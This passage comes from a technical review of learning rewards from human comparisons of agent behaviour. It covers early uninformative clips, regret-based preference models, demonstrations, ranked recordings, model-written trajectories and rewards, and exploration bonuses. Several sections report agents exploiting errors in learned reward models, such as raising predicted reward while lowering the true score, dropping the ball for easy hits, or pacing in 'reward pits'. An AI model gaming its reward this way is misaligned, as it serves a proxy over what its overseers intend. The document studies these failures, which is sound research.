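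This early advantage is evidence against the idea that people cannot judge poor behaviour at all, but it was small and brief. The scores come from policies that had trained for only 20,000 steps since the first labels, when even the policy trained on the true reward had not been learning for long. Over the first 190,000 steps, the two kinds of label did about equally well, averaging 0.56 for the crowd and 0.54 for the synthetic labeller on walking. After that, the synthetic labels were ahead on all three tasks.

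Even pairs that people disagreed on were of some use for training. Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement and got scores of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running. A random 100 pairs gave better scores for standing (0.66) and walking (0.87). The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst score on every task, but still reached 0.44 for standing, 0.49 for walking and 0.87 for running.

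The results from later in training are harder to interpret. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from the weaker final policies that people struggle to compare behaviour that is already close to the goal. They also infer from the growing agreement and slight fall in ties that the comparisons became easier. Both conclusions could be true if people came to agree on something other than the programmed reward. For instance, the policy that was meant to learn to walk from the crowd's answers ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground.

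The study varied the stage of training, which changed both the quality of the behaviour and the similarity of the clips. Later pairs may have included one clearly better clip more often. To separate the effects of quality and similarity, someone would have to show people pairs of poor clips and pairs of good clips with the same difference in return, and nobody seems to have done so.

### Judging choices as well as outcomes

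So far, the correct answer has been the one that follows from the return. But people may prefer one clip even when the returns are equal, and they may have good reason to. The Enduro labellers who rewarded progress towards passing a car went beyond the instructions from Christiano and colleagues, which mentioned only passing cars and avoiding being passed. The agent trained on their answers beat A3C and roughly matched DQN, another standard algorithm. The experiment varied who gave the answers but did not control the quality or similarity of the clips, so it is only indirect evidence that people can judge poor driving.

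The Enduro labellers' behaviour fits a different model of how people compare clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount of future return that the agent threw away. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that a perfect agent could still collect from state $s$. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip with return $R$ is

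$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

A clip of perfect play has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same logistic curve as before, but it depends on the difference in regret instead of the difference in return.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so that $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of $-2$, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal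 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), uses a similar pair with the same regret of 4.

The worse driver can even have the higher return. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher return because the crash has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

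In a test of the model on people, participants compared short routes of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Each participant first learned the rules by driving the van. Excluding those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model predicted the answers better but still left much of what people chose unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to favour the route that left the van in a better position.

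Knox and colleagues also tested random behaviour with simulated labellers. They created 100 variants of the delivery task and made each clip from a random starting square and three random moves. Learning from regret-based answers led to near-optimal driving more often than learning from return-based ones, whatever the number of comparisons. An agent can therefore learn a task from random clips if the judge recognises good choices in them. The clips also started all over the map, so they covered a range of states that a robot lying on the floor does not reach.

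Most systems still interpret answers as judgements of return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), from the same line of research, says this model still appeals because it is simple and much other work builds on it. If people judge by regret instead, such a system learns to reward progress itself. This seems to have helped in Enduro, but it is not what the reward model is supposed to represent.

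The regret model also requires more of labellers, because they have to recognise a good choice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to do so where they lack expertise, and they designed their delivery task to make bad behaviour easy to spot. Anyone can see on a map whether the van is getting closer to its destination, but few people could say whether a toppled robot that bends one knee is any closer to standing up.

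## What happens to learning when early comparisons say little?

If no labeller can tell whether a toppled robot that bends one knee is closer to standing up, the reward model learns almost nothing about which knee movements to reward. It still assigns a reward to every knee movement, and the policy trains on those rewards. The next clips show the resulting behaviour, and whether they are more informative than the last ones is partly luck.

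### How poor behaviour can sustain itself

Suppose the two-legged robot's reward model, trained only on falls, assigns low reward to movement. The policy then learns to move less, until the robot mostly lies still. Nearly every new pair shows two motionless robots with almost the same features, so $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero and no answer changes the reward model much.

Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the learned reward every 100,000 steps, and this rescaling keeps errors in the reward harmful. If the compared clips contain only failures, the policy still gets a full-strength reward for the differences between them.

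When the reward model overrates a behaviour, the policy produces more of it, so it soon appears in clips and the labeller can correct the error by choosing something better if the other clip shows it. But when the reward model underrates a behaviour, the policy avoids it, so the labeller never gets to correct the mistake. This fits the finding by Ibarz and colleagues that agents kept exploiting errors in the reward model only when the team had stopped collecting comparisons.

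A theorem in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows how long an algorithm can overlook a better option. The algorithm repeatedly draws two actions from its own policy, gets a comparison and updates the policy. There are only two possible actions, and a setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training pulls the policy back towards its starting point. For any small $\beta$, there is a starting policy from which the algorithm has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best result for

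$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The starting policy almost never takes the better action, so nearly every pair compares the worse action with itself. If the better action has a 1 in 268,000 chance of coming up, there is a 37% chance that 134,000 pairs never include it. The theorem describes an unfavourable start in a very simple problem, but a more careful labeller could not shorten the wait.

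*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports simulated experiments in which existing methods could get trapped in a behaviour that no small change would improve, and then needed excessive feedback. These methods did substantially worse when the simulated labellers made mistakes when comparing similar clips.

### When chance progress is enough

An agent can still get past near-random behaviour if it makes some progress by chance, often enough for the progress to appear in the clips and clearly enough for the labeller to notice.

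In Pong, an untrained agent loses points constantly, but it sometimes hits the ball. A clip in which it loses a point is worse than one in which it doesn't, so the reward model can soon learn to penalise missing the ball. As the agent returns more balls, some get past the opponent, and the labeller can start to favour scoring as well. Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent could learn Pong from very few synthetic answers, with or without demonstrations.

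In the independent reproduction of OpenAI's method, a human labeller could also make useful comparisons when the goal in Enduro was to stay level with other cars, because even a bad driver is briefly level with another car when one overtakes the other. By the end of training, the comparisons covered almost every position the car could have on the track. This worked with a single reward model, randomly chosen pairs and a constant rate of questions.

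Once the agent improves, the labeller has to compare its better clips with each other. Comparing a clip of decent driving with one of random driving is not very useful, because beating a much weaker policy reveals little about how to improve further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point about weaker policies in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, a theoretical analysis of language-model training.

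### Training the reward model before the policy

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models for 200 *epochs*, or passes, on the opening comparisons, hoping to make the agents less likely to learn bad behaviour that they could not unlearn. Fitting the available answers first makes sense, but repeating them adds no information. The researchers held back about 37% of the answers from each reward model to check its predictions, which left 316 of the opening 500 for training. If only ten of the 500 pairs compare a success with a failure, each model trains on about six of them. Training for 200 epochs repeats those six pairs 200 times, but gives the model no examples of behaviour that the random policy never produced.

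The system had other features that could help it recover from a bad start. In Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so the opening batch eventually dropped out of the data. After that, the batch affected training only through the policy it had helped to shape. In the robotics tasks, a small bonus for unpredictable actions encouraged the policy to keep exploring while the reward model changed.

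None of the team's ablations left out the 200 epochs, so it is unclear how much they contribute. By default, the imitation library trains the reward model for 200 times the usual number of epochs, although its short example turns this off. The Enduro reproduction also used 200 epochs when starting fresh, but its instructions suggest ten when saved answers already exist.

### Comparisons gathered only at the beginning

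A reward model that is good at the start can become inadequate later. In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A synthetic labeller gave 700 answers for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The agents performed poorly, and some behaved bizarrely.

According to the team, the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the policy encounters different situations as it learns. The endless rallies in Pong probably happened because random play provided many examples of lost points but few of points won. An agent trained on those comparisons could learn to return every ball but have no reason to aim past the opponent.

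Misjudgement cannot explain the result, because the labeller was synthetic. A shortage of comparisons cannot explain it either, because the standard method used about as many. But the ablation changed two things at once, since it took clips only from a random policy and stopped collecting comparisons before the policy started learning.

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when human comparisons stop after a reward model has been trained on good play. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on their output. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero they did much worse, because they learned to raise the predicted reward in ways that lowered the true score.

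Learning can therefore suffer badly when people stop comparing new clips, even if the comparisons already collected include good behaviour. The Pong ablation is good evidence that labelling should continue during training, but it does not show how much of the harm came from the poor quality of the early clips.

### Nine Atari games without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of agents that never start learning. They used six games from the 2017 experiments and added Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, which are hard to explore. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 before training and the rest at a falling rate. The reduced schedules had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A synthetic labeller judged most of the comparisons, and the team repeated each of these experiments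 three times.

Some agents began by imitating an expert player. The agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and additional comparisons did not improve their scores in Hero.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a near-random policy gave people little to compare because it almost never reached the first reward. To earn that reward, the player's character has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to a key. With a 10% chance of completing each of these five parts, it would reach the key in one attempt out of 100,000. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

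Each pair in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments contained 50 steps, so the first 500 pairs contained 25,000. If the agent acted at random, there was about a 5% chance that the labeller saw even one reward in them. Over all 6,800 pairs, or 340,000 steps, random play would raise that chance to only 49%. The actual chance was probably lower, because after the first round the agents chose a random action just 1% of the time and otherwise followed what they had learned.

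Most of the answers must therefore have been ties. Ibarz and colleagues confirm that Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had a high proportion of ties. Christiano and colleagues had reported that ties never made up a large majority of their data, but neither game was among the seven they used.

The few comparisons in which the synthetic labeller preferred one clip may have been misleading. The labeller treated the end of a game as a penalty, so it preferred clips in which the game continued over clips in which it ended. When almost no clip contains any points, most of these preferences would teach the agent only to stay alive, which it can do by hardly moving. This would resemble the Pong agents that learned to avoid losing, although Ibarz and colleagues do not report whether it happened.

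### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues had contractors label comparisons for all nine games. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Rewarding promising moves could give people an advantage over a synthetic labeller when those moves earn points only much later, but the contractors' preference created what the team calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

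Suppose a labeller prefers clips in which the character walks towards a ladder and does not mind when it walks away. The reward model might then give 1 for each step towards the ladder and 0 for each step back. The agent can then earn a point every two steps by pacing back and forth, without climbing the ladder. If the model gave -1 for each step back, pacing would earn nothing overall.

More labelling would not necessarily fix this, because the labeller keeps preferring the clips that created the problem. The contractors also labelled new clips only about every six hours. Between rounds the agent trained for about 1.2 million steps, long enough to settle into a habit before anyone saw it.

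Generous labels caused similar trouble elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, and agents sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Enduro, by contrast, rewarding progress towards passing a car had helped Christiano and colleagues' agent, perhaps because a driver that keeps gaining on the next car eventually passes it.

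The human results come from one run per game and schedule, and random labelling errors explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge. All of these agents started from demonstrations, so their early behaviour was not near-random. The reward pits therefore show that labellers can mislead a reasonably competent agent, but they provide little evidence about how people would judge clips from an untrained one.

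### Are the comparisons to blame?

The agents that learned without demonstrations had a synthetic labeller, so their failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye cannot be due to the labeller misjudging clips. The clips contained too little to compare, but better comparisons would not necessarily have made the agents succeed.

To find out, we can look at agents that received the true score at every step and so needed no comparisons. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports results for such agents, which used the same basic learning algorithm as Ibarz and colleagues' agents and also had no demonstrations. The table shows both sets of results.

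| Game | Trained on 6,800 comparisons | Trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 154 |
| Hero | No gain from more comparisons | 22,290 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 20,694 |
| Breakout | 100 | 275 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,863 |
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 5,401 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Pong | 19 | 17 |

Small differences in the table mean little because the right-hand column gives average scores over each agent's best stretch of training, while the middle column gives scores from the end of training. Ibarz and colleagues also hid the score display and did not tell their agents when a game had ended.

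In Montezuma's Revenge, even an agent with a perfect reward signal scored practically nothing. In Private Eye it scored 154, while the expert's recorded games averaged about 72,000. When an agent almost never reaches a reward, it cannot learn from the true score, and a labeller has nothing to compare in its clips. Poor exploration would have been enough to cause the failure in both games, so we cannot conclude from them that uninformative comparisons caused it.

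Comparisons may still have made success even less likely. Random play for 50 million steps would earn about 100 rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on the true score can learn from all of them, but the labeller sees less than 1% of the steps and would probably see at most one reward.

Results on Enduro also suggest that exploration matters a great deal. With synthetic comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' agent scored about 0, while Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 1,400 to 1,600. The main difference was the learning algorithm, A3C in 2017 and a version of DQN in 2018. A3C also has trouble learning Enduro from the true score, while DQN does well, so the algorithm mattered more than whether the reward came from comparisons or from the game. The two systems differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled test.

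Comparisons are a more plausible cause of poor learning in Qbert and Hero, where agents trained on the true score learned a good deal without demonstrations. More comparisons did not seem to close the gap. Qbert agents averaged 5,800 points with 6,800 comparisons and 7,800 points with half as many.

Poor early clips are only one possible cause of weak performance. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models fitted the answers to comparisons less well in Hero and Qbert than in several other games. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly, since a labeller gives the same answer whether one clip beats another by 1 point or by 90. Either problem could hold an agent back even after it has begun to play well.

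In the hardest games, a remedy has to get the agent to places where it can earn rewards, because clearer comparisons of the same failed attempts would not be enough. Doing so will also give the labeller more informative clips. If the agent then learns, researchers cannot tell from the improvement alone whether it needed better exploration, better comparisons or both.

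## Does starting from better behaviour help?

If a near-random policy produces clips that are hardly worth comparing, one remedy is to obtain better behaviour before the first comparison. Developers can first train the policy on something other than comparisons so that its clips show some competence, much as they train language models on written examples before anyone compares the models' answers. Or they can leave the policy alone and add competent clips from another source to the pool from which they draw pairs to compare.

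Adding clips mostly affects the comparisons, while training the policy first also changes which states it explores. Adding clips is therefore a better test of whether poor early comparisons limit learning.

### Imitating an expert first

Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents to imitate an expert before asking for any comparisons. The method has five steps.

1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine episodes of each game.
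2. The policy trains on 20,000 batches of these recordings. An imitation loss pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
3. The resulting imitator plays the game. The program cuts the first 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the labeller compares them.
4. The reward model trains on the answers. The policy then trains on another 60,000 batches of the recordings, this time with the predicted rewards attached.
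5. The usual loop of playing, comparing and training begins. The recordings stay in the policy's training data, and the imitation loss still applies to them.

The table shows average scores with the full schedule of 6,800 synthetic comparisons. The agents in the last column also trained on labels that the program generated from the demonstrations.

| Game | Expert | No demonstrations | Demonstrations and automatic labels |
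|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | -8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games, even without the automatic labels. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve the scores significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

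Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations also typically halved the human effort needed to reach a given score. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the first agent required about three hours of human work, including 84 minutes of recorded play, compared with about nine hours for the second. The estimate excludes the time the expert spent getting good at the game.

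In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance. The expert averaged 641 points, far less than the agents could reach on their own, and the imitation loss kept pulling the policy back towards the expert's driving. In Seaquest, the expert was excellent, but no agent learned to bring its submarine up for air. An agent could make up for the small penalty at the end of a game by using the extra time to shoot enemies.

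### Did the demonstrations improve the comparisons?

The demonstrations gave the labeller better clips and led the agent to rewards it would never have found otherwise, and the imitation loss continued to guide the agent throughout training. Because these effects occurred together, the results don't show that clearer early comparisons caused the gains.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the imitation loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, demonstrations probably did more than improve the first comparisons, because otherwise removing the imitation loss later should have done little damage.

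In Private Eye, an agent that only imitated the expert did better than one that imitated the expert and then learned from comparisons of its own clips. Because so many comparisons in that game were ties, the reward model had little to learn from, and its errors may have led the policy away from the expert's route.

There is no comparable evidence about people, because every run with human labellers started from demonstrations.

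### Automatic labels

In some runs, the program also labelled pairs automatically. It paired each of the 1,000 clips in the opening batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the winner. This increased the opening batch from 500 labelled pairs to 1,500.

The automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained with and without these labels imitated the same recordings, so this is the study's best evidence that more informative early comparisons help.

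The automatic labels probably helped because they reward progress that doesn't earn points. Suppose one clip from Montezuma's Revenge shows the expert climbing towards the key and another shows the agent standing still. Neither clip earns points, so the synthetic labeller would call them a tie. The automatic label marks the expert's clip as better, and from many such labels the reward model can learn to favour places along the expert's route. This is partly imitation. Ibarz and colleagues compare it to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

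Automatic labels can also pass on an expert's weaknesses. In Breakout, a player can score heavily by tunnelling through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. The demonstrations never include this strategy, and adding the automatic labels lowered the scores.

Pairs that compare a demonstration with an early clip are useful at the start, but even with a perfect expert they soon become too easy to teach the reward model fine distinctions. Like the 2017 system, this one assumes a 10% chance of a random answer. Once the reward model gives the demonstration a return 5 higher than the early clip, the loss on that pair is 0.058, and a larger gap can't bring it below 0.051. Further training on the pair then changes almost nothing, even if the model can't yet distinguish excellent play from adequate play.

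A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is, so the reward model can learn that a reward of 100 is much better than one of 11 only from comparisons that link the two. A batch that only compares expert clips with early ones has none of these. Comparing expert clips with each other is not enough to fix this. When Ibarz and colleagues requested labels for pairs of demonstration clips, performance did not change.

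### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

Demonstrations of varying quality can supply the intermediate behaviour that a near-random policy lacks. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For each Atari game, they took 12 recordings of an agent at different points in its training, which need at most 66 comparisons to rank.

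T-REX then cuts matching snippets, 50 to 100 observations long, from two recordings and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as better. In most games, this produced 6,000 training pairs from the ranking. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good recording has dull stretches, but the errors partly cancel out. The snippet from the better recording never starts earlier than the one from the worse recording, which biases the reward model towards giving higher rewards as a game progresses.

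With correct rankings, the trained agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 221. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the agent scored zero. These scores are the best of three runs. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, similar to the endless rallies played by the 2017 agents that had learned only from early comparisons.

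In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a reward learned from bad behaviour led to better behaviour, but not to running. The nine worst recordings showed the robot crawling, and the best of them covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX, which learned a reward from the ranked recordings, produced a policy that covered 46.9 but still crawled. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199. The reward model learned from the ranking to favour speed, but no recording showed the robot running.

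Brown and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rank the Atari recordings in pairs, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. That answer was right on 88% of Breakout pairs but only 59% of the 58 Enduro pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The agent trained on the workers' Enduro rankings scored practically zero, while one trained on correct rankings scored 587. The driving in these recordings was poor, with a best score of 84, so this is some evidence that people struggle to rank bad driving. However, the workers had only a brief description of the game, and some may have clicked at random.

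Even with this method, the team used Enduro recordings only from training update 3,100 onwards, because the agent that produced them had scored nothing for its first 3,000 updates.

People may not have to do the ranking. When Brown and colleagues assumed that later recordings were better than earlier ones, the robots did about as well in most cases. But the agent in the recordings had improved by training on the true reward, which is missing when people's comparisons are most needed. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) presents D-REX, a version that doesn't need such an agent. It trains a policy to copy a demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the copy's actions, and ranks the noisier behaviour as worse.

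*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that more noise may not always worsen performance in complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX train the policy on a fixed reward model, which may be wrong about states that the demonstrations never reached. Ranked demonstrations are therefore more promising as a starting point than as a replacement for comparing new clips during training.

### Trajectories written by a language model

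A demonstration usually requires someone who can perform the task. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to generate the starting trajectories. For a task such as pressing a button, the model divided the movement into three to five phases, wrote a program for each, and ran the programs with different starting positions and settings. The resulting 200 trajectories went into the pool before training.

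Some of the generated trajectories completed the task, while others moved towards the button and tried to press it but missed. Wang and colleagues used the trajectories as *anchors*, reference points that make a comparison easier to answer, without assuming that they were better than the agent's own. Even a near miss shows clear progress next to a robot arm waving at random, and comparing a near miss with a success can teach the finer distinction that automatic labels leave out.

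GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, made all the training comparisons. It judged each pair twice, once from the recorded numbers and once from selected images, and a set of rules combined the verdicts. People labelled only 200 pairs, to check GPT-4o's accuracy.

PRIMT was tested on two walking or balancing tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. It did better than four other methods that used language or vision models as judges. On average, its final results were 68% to 117% higher than those of a method that judged images alone, depending on the benchmark. It came close to a system with a synthetic labeller and beat it on two tasks.

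Most of that advantage probably did not come from the starting trajectories. Wang and colleagues ran the system without them in two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. The agent learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final success rate. Removing a different component lowered the final results much more. That component creates a slightly worse copy of a preferred trajectory by making small changes to it, which helps the reward model find the moments that matter.

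The starting trajectories did reduce the share of early comparisons that the judge could not decide, as intended. But all the agents, including those without these trajectories, first explored without a task, so the experiment shows only what the trajectories add to an already more varied start. The agents could also receive up to 20,000 comparisons, which gave them plenty of opportunity to recover from a slow start. A faster start might matter more with 700 comparisons, as in the 2017 robotics experiments.

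This also doesn't fully separate the effect of better comparisons from that of better exploration. The generated trajectories were added to the stored experience that the policy also learns from, so they may have taught it directly.

One of the rival methods had a language model edit the agent's trajectories and assumed the edited version was always better. It learned slowly in the more complex robot-arm tasks, and Wang and colleagues blame that assumption. Their explanation fits what happened with automatic labels in Breakout, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

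### A rough reward before the comparisons

An agent can also gain some competence by training on an imperfect reward. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text, to write a reward program from a description of the task. The program could use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between its gripper and a drawer handle, and not the goal's exact coordinates, which are available only in the simulator.

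The policy first trains on this rough reward while the system collects comparisons. Once the rough reward has stopped improving for a set number of episodes, the system switches to the reward model trained on the comparisons. After the switch, the policy alternates with one that acts at random. The probability of a random interlude falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so an interlude is a tenth as likely at episode 100 as at episode 1.

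A vision-language model also made the comparisons, judging two still images at a time and giving no preference when it detected no clear difference. The table shows the average success rate near the end of training in six simulated robot-arm tasks, over five runs. One rival method used a model-written reward throughout training, and another used only a vision-language model's comparisons.

| Task | Model-written reward only | Comparisons only | SPEAR |
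|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 35% | 34% | 86% |
| Close a drawer | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Press a button | 54% | 18% | 67% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 9% | 75% | 95% |
| Close a door | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Open a window | 88% | 69% | 85% |
| Average | 63% | 65% | 89% |

The largest gain was in opening a drawer, where each source of reward failed about two-thirds of the time when used alone. PEBBLE, trained with a synthetic labeller, succeeded 10% of the time, so correct answers were not enough to learn this task.

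SPEAR also chooses its comparisons differently. It scores each pair by multiplying the pair's expected information by the predicted probability that the vision-language model will answer. A pair with 0.9 bits of expected information and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 bits and an 80% chance scores 0.40. In a separate test on opening a drawer, choosing pairs this way led to 81% success, compared with 14% for random pairs. The better results in the table are therefore partly due to better-chosen pairs.

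In another test, which used a single unnamed task, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the head start. A simulated judge used the true reward to answer the comparisons, with errors and refusals modelled on those of five vision-language models.

| Exploration method | Success midway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 2% | 25% |
| Random interludes only | 26% | 74% |
| Rough reward only | 40% | 67% |
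| Both | 93% | 88% |

The rough reward clearly helped, but by the end of training the random interludes alone had helped about as much. The difference between 74% and 67% means little, because results varied by around 20 points between runs. By the middle of training, the two together had produced a far better policy than either did alone. The rough reward gets the arm to the object, where random actions can produce contacts that they would rarely produce from the starting position.

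The team also trained a real robot arm on three of the tasks. It learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps, about five hours of movement, with 720 comparisons by a smaller vision-language model. A person had to put the objects back after every episode. The team tested no other method on the robot, so the result shows that the approach is practical but not how much the rough reward contributed.

### What a head start can cost

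The method of Ibarz and colleagues needs someone who can play the game well and a record of every action they took. The recordings also have to look exactly like what the agent sees. When the team accidentally hid the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's images, scores dropped to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. T-REX doesn't need a record of the actions, so it could learn from video alone, but it still needs recordings of varying quality.

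A language model removes the need for a skilled player but requires other knowledge, such as the positions of the door and its target in Wang and colleagues' example prompt for opening a door. Using language and vision models throughout PRIMT cost between $80 and $124 on average, depending on the benchmark, and took up to 69% more training time than the image-based method. The PRIMT team estimates that 20,000 human answers would cost $1,000 to $2,000. A model may not be able to write useful trajectories or rewards for a backflip, or for anything else that is easy to recognise but hard to describe in distances and positions.

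The head start can also lead the agent towards the wrong behaviour, and how much this matters depends on whether the system can later stop using it. In Enduro, the imitation loss held the agent back until the team phased it out, but phasing it out hurt the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. SPEAR drops its rough reward completely. In the ball-pushing task, training on a model-written reward alone worked only 9% of the time, yet SPEAR reached 95%, so a poor first reward did not prevent it from learning the task.

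However, the switch happens when the rough reward stops rising, whether or not that reward is a good measure. Training on a misguided reward therefore continues as long as the agent keeps finding ways to increase it. Even after the switch, the policy starts from the habits it has learned, and most of the clips given to the reward model show those habits. Adding random interludes raised the final success rate from 67% to 88%, which suggests that an agent with a head start still needs to explore beyond the behaviour it starts with.

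## Can clearer pairs be found without a teacher's example?

Demonstrations and rough rewards both require a person or model that knows roughly how to do the task. Without one, developers can still try to improve the first comparisons by letting the agent explore before anyone labels its behaviour, so that its clips vary more, and then choosing carefully which clips to pair.

### Rewarding the agent for reaching new states

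PEBBLE begins with a period of exploration. There is no reward model yet, so the agent earns its reward by entering states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert.$$

Here $s$ is the current state, written as a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the agent's memory. If the robot returns to a pose it has held many times, the neighbours are close and the reward is low. In an unfamiliar pose the neighbours are far away, and every doubling of the distance adds 0.69 to the reward. The reward in a region falls as the agent visits it more, so the agent has to reach new regions to keep its reward high. The average reward over all visited states increases with an estimate of their entropy, which is highest when the visits are spread evenly.

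Lee and colleagues let the agent explore in this way for 10,000 time steps, or about ten episodes of a walking task, before asking for comparisons. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the reward for every stored step, so the policy can keep learning from old experience. With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic labeller, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks.

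An ablation tested the exploration phase on one of these tasks, in which a four-legged robot called Quadruped learns to walk. Each agent received 1,400 comparisons, and the team ran every variant ten times. The agents that explored first learned faster and ended with higher returns. The labeller was synthetic, so this gain cannot have come from clips that were easier to judge.

Lee and colleagues credit the more varied clips, which gave the reward model more to learn from. But the 10,000 exploratory steps also stayed in the agent's memory, and the policy could learn from them directly once they had been assigned rewards. The team also added the exploration phase to its own version of the 2017 method, which learns only from fresh experience, and performance improved on Quadruped and a two-legged walker. Reusing old experience cannot explain that improvement, but the policy's better starting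 point might.

There is less evidence from human labellers. Lee and colleagues did the labelling themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas OpenAI's 2017 backflip took about 900. But the two systems differ in many ways, and no experiment with human labellers tested the method without exploration. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd agreed only slightly more often than chance on clips from a walker that had already explored for 9,000 steps, so that much exploration evidently does not make clips easy to judge. It may still have helped, since the crowd saw no clips from a walker that had not explored.

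### When exploration misses the task

A robot arm can explore for a long time without doing anything relevant. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh left the exploration phase out of all their experiments because it had not helped much with robot arms. They suggest that a running or walking robot can quickly cover enough of its possible states, while an arm has to reach a particular object and then handle it in a particular way. They do not publish the supporting measurements.

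The exploration formula makes their explanation plausible. Suppose the state records the positions of the gripper and a drawer, both in centimetres. Moving the gripper 20 centimetres into an empty corner changes the state as much as pulling the drawer open 20 centimetres, and is far easier to do by accident. The arm can earn plenty of reward by moving through empty air. A rough reward such as SPEAR's would draw the arm towards the handle, but whoever writes that reward has to know that the handle matters.

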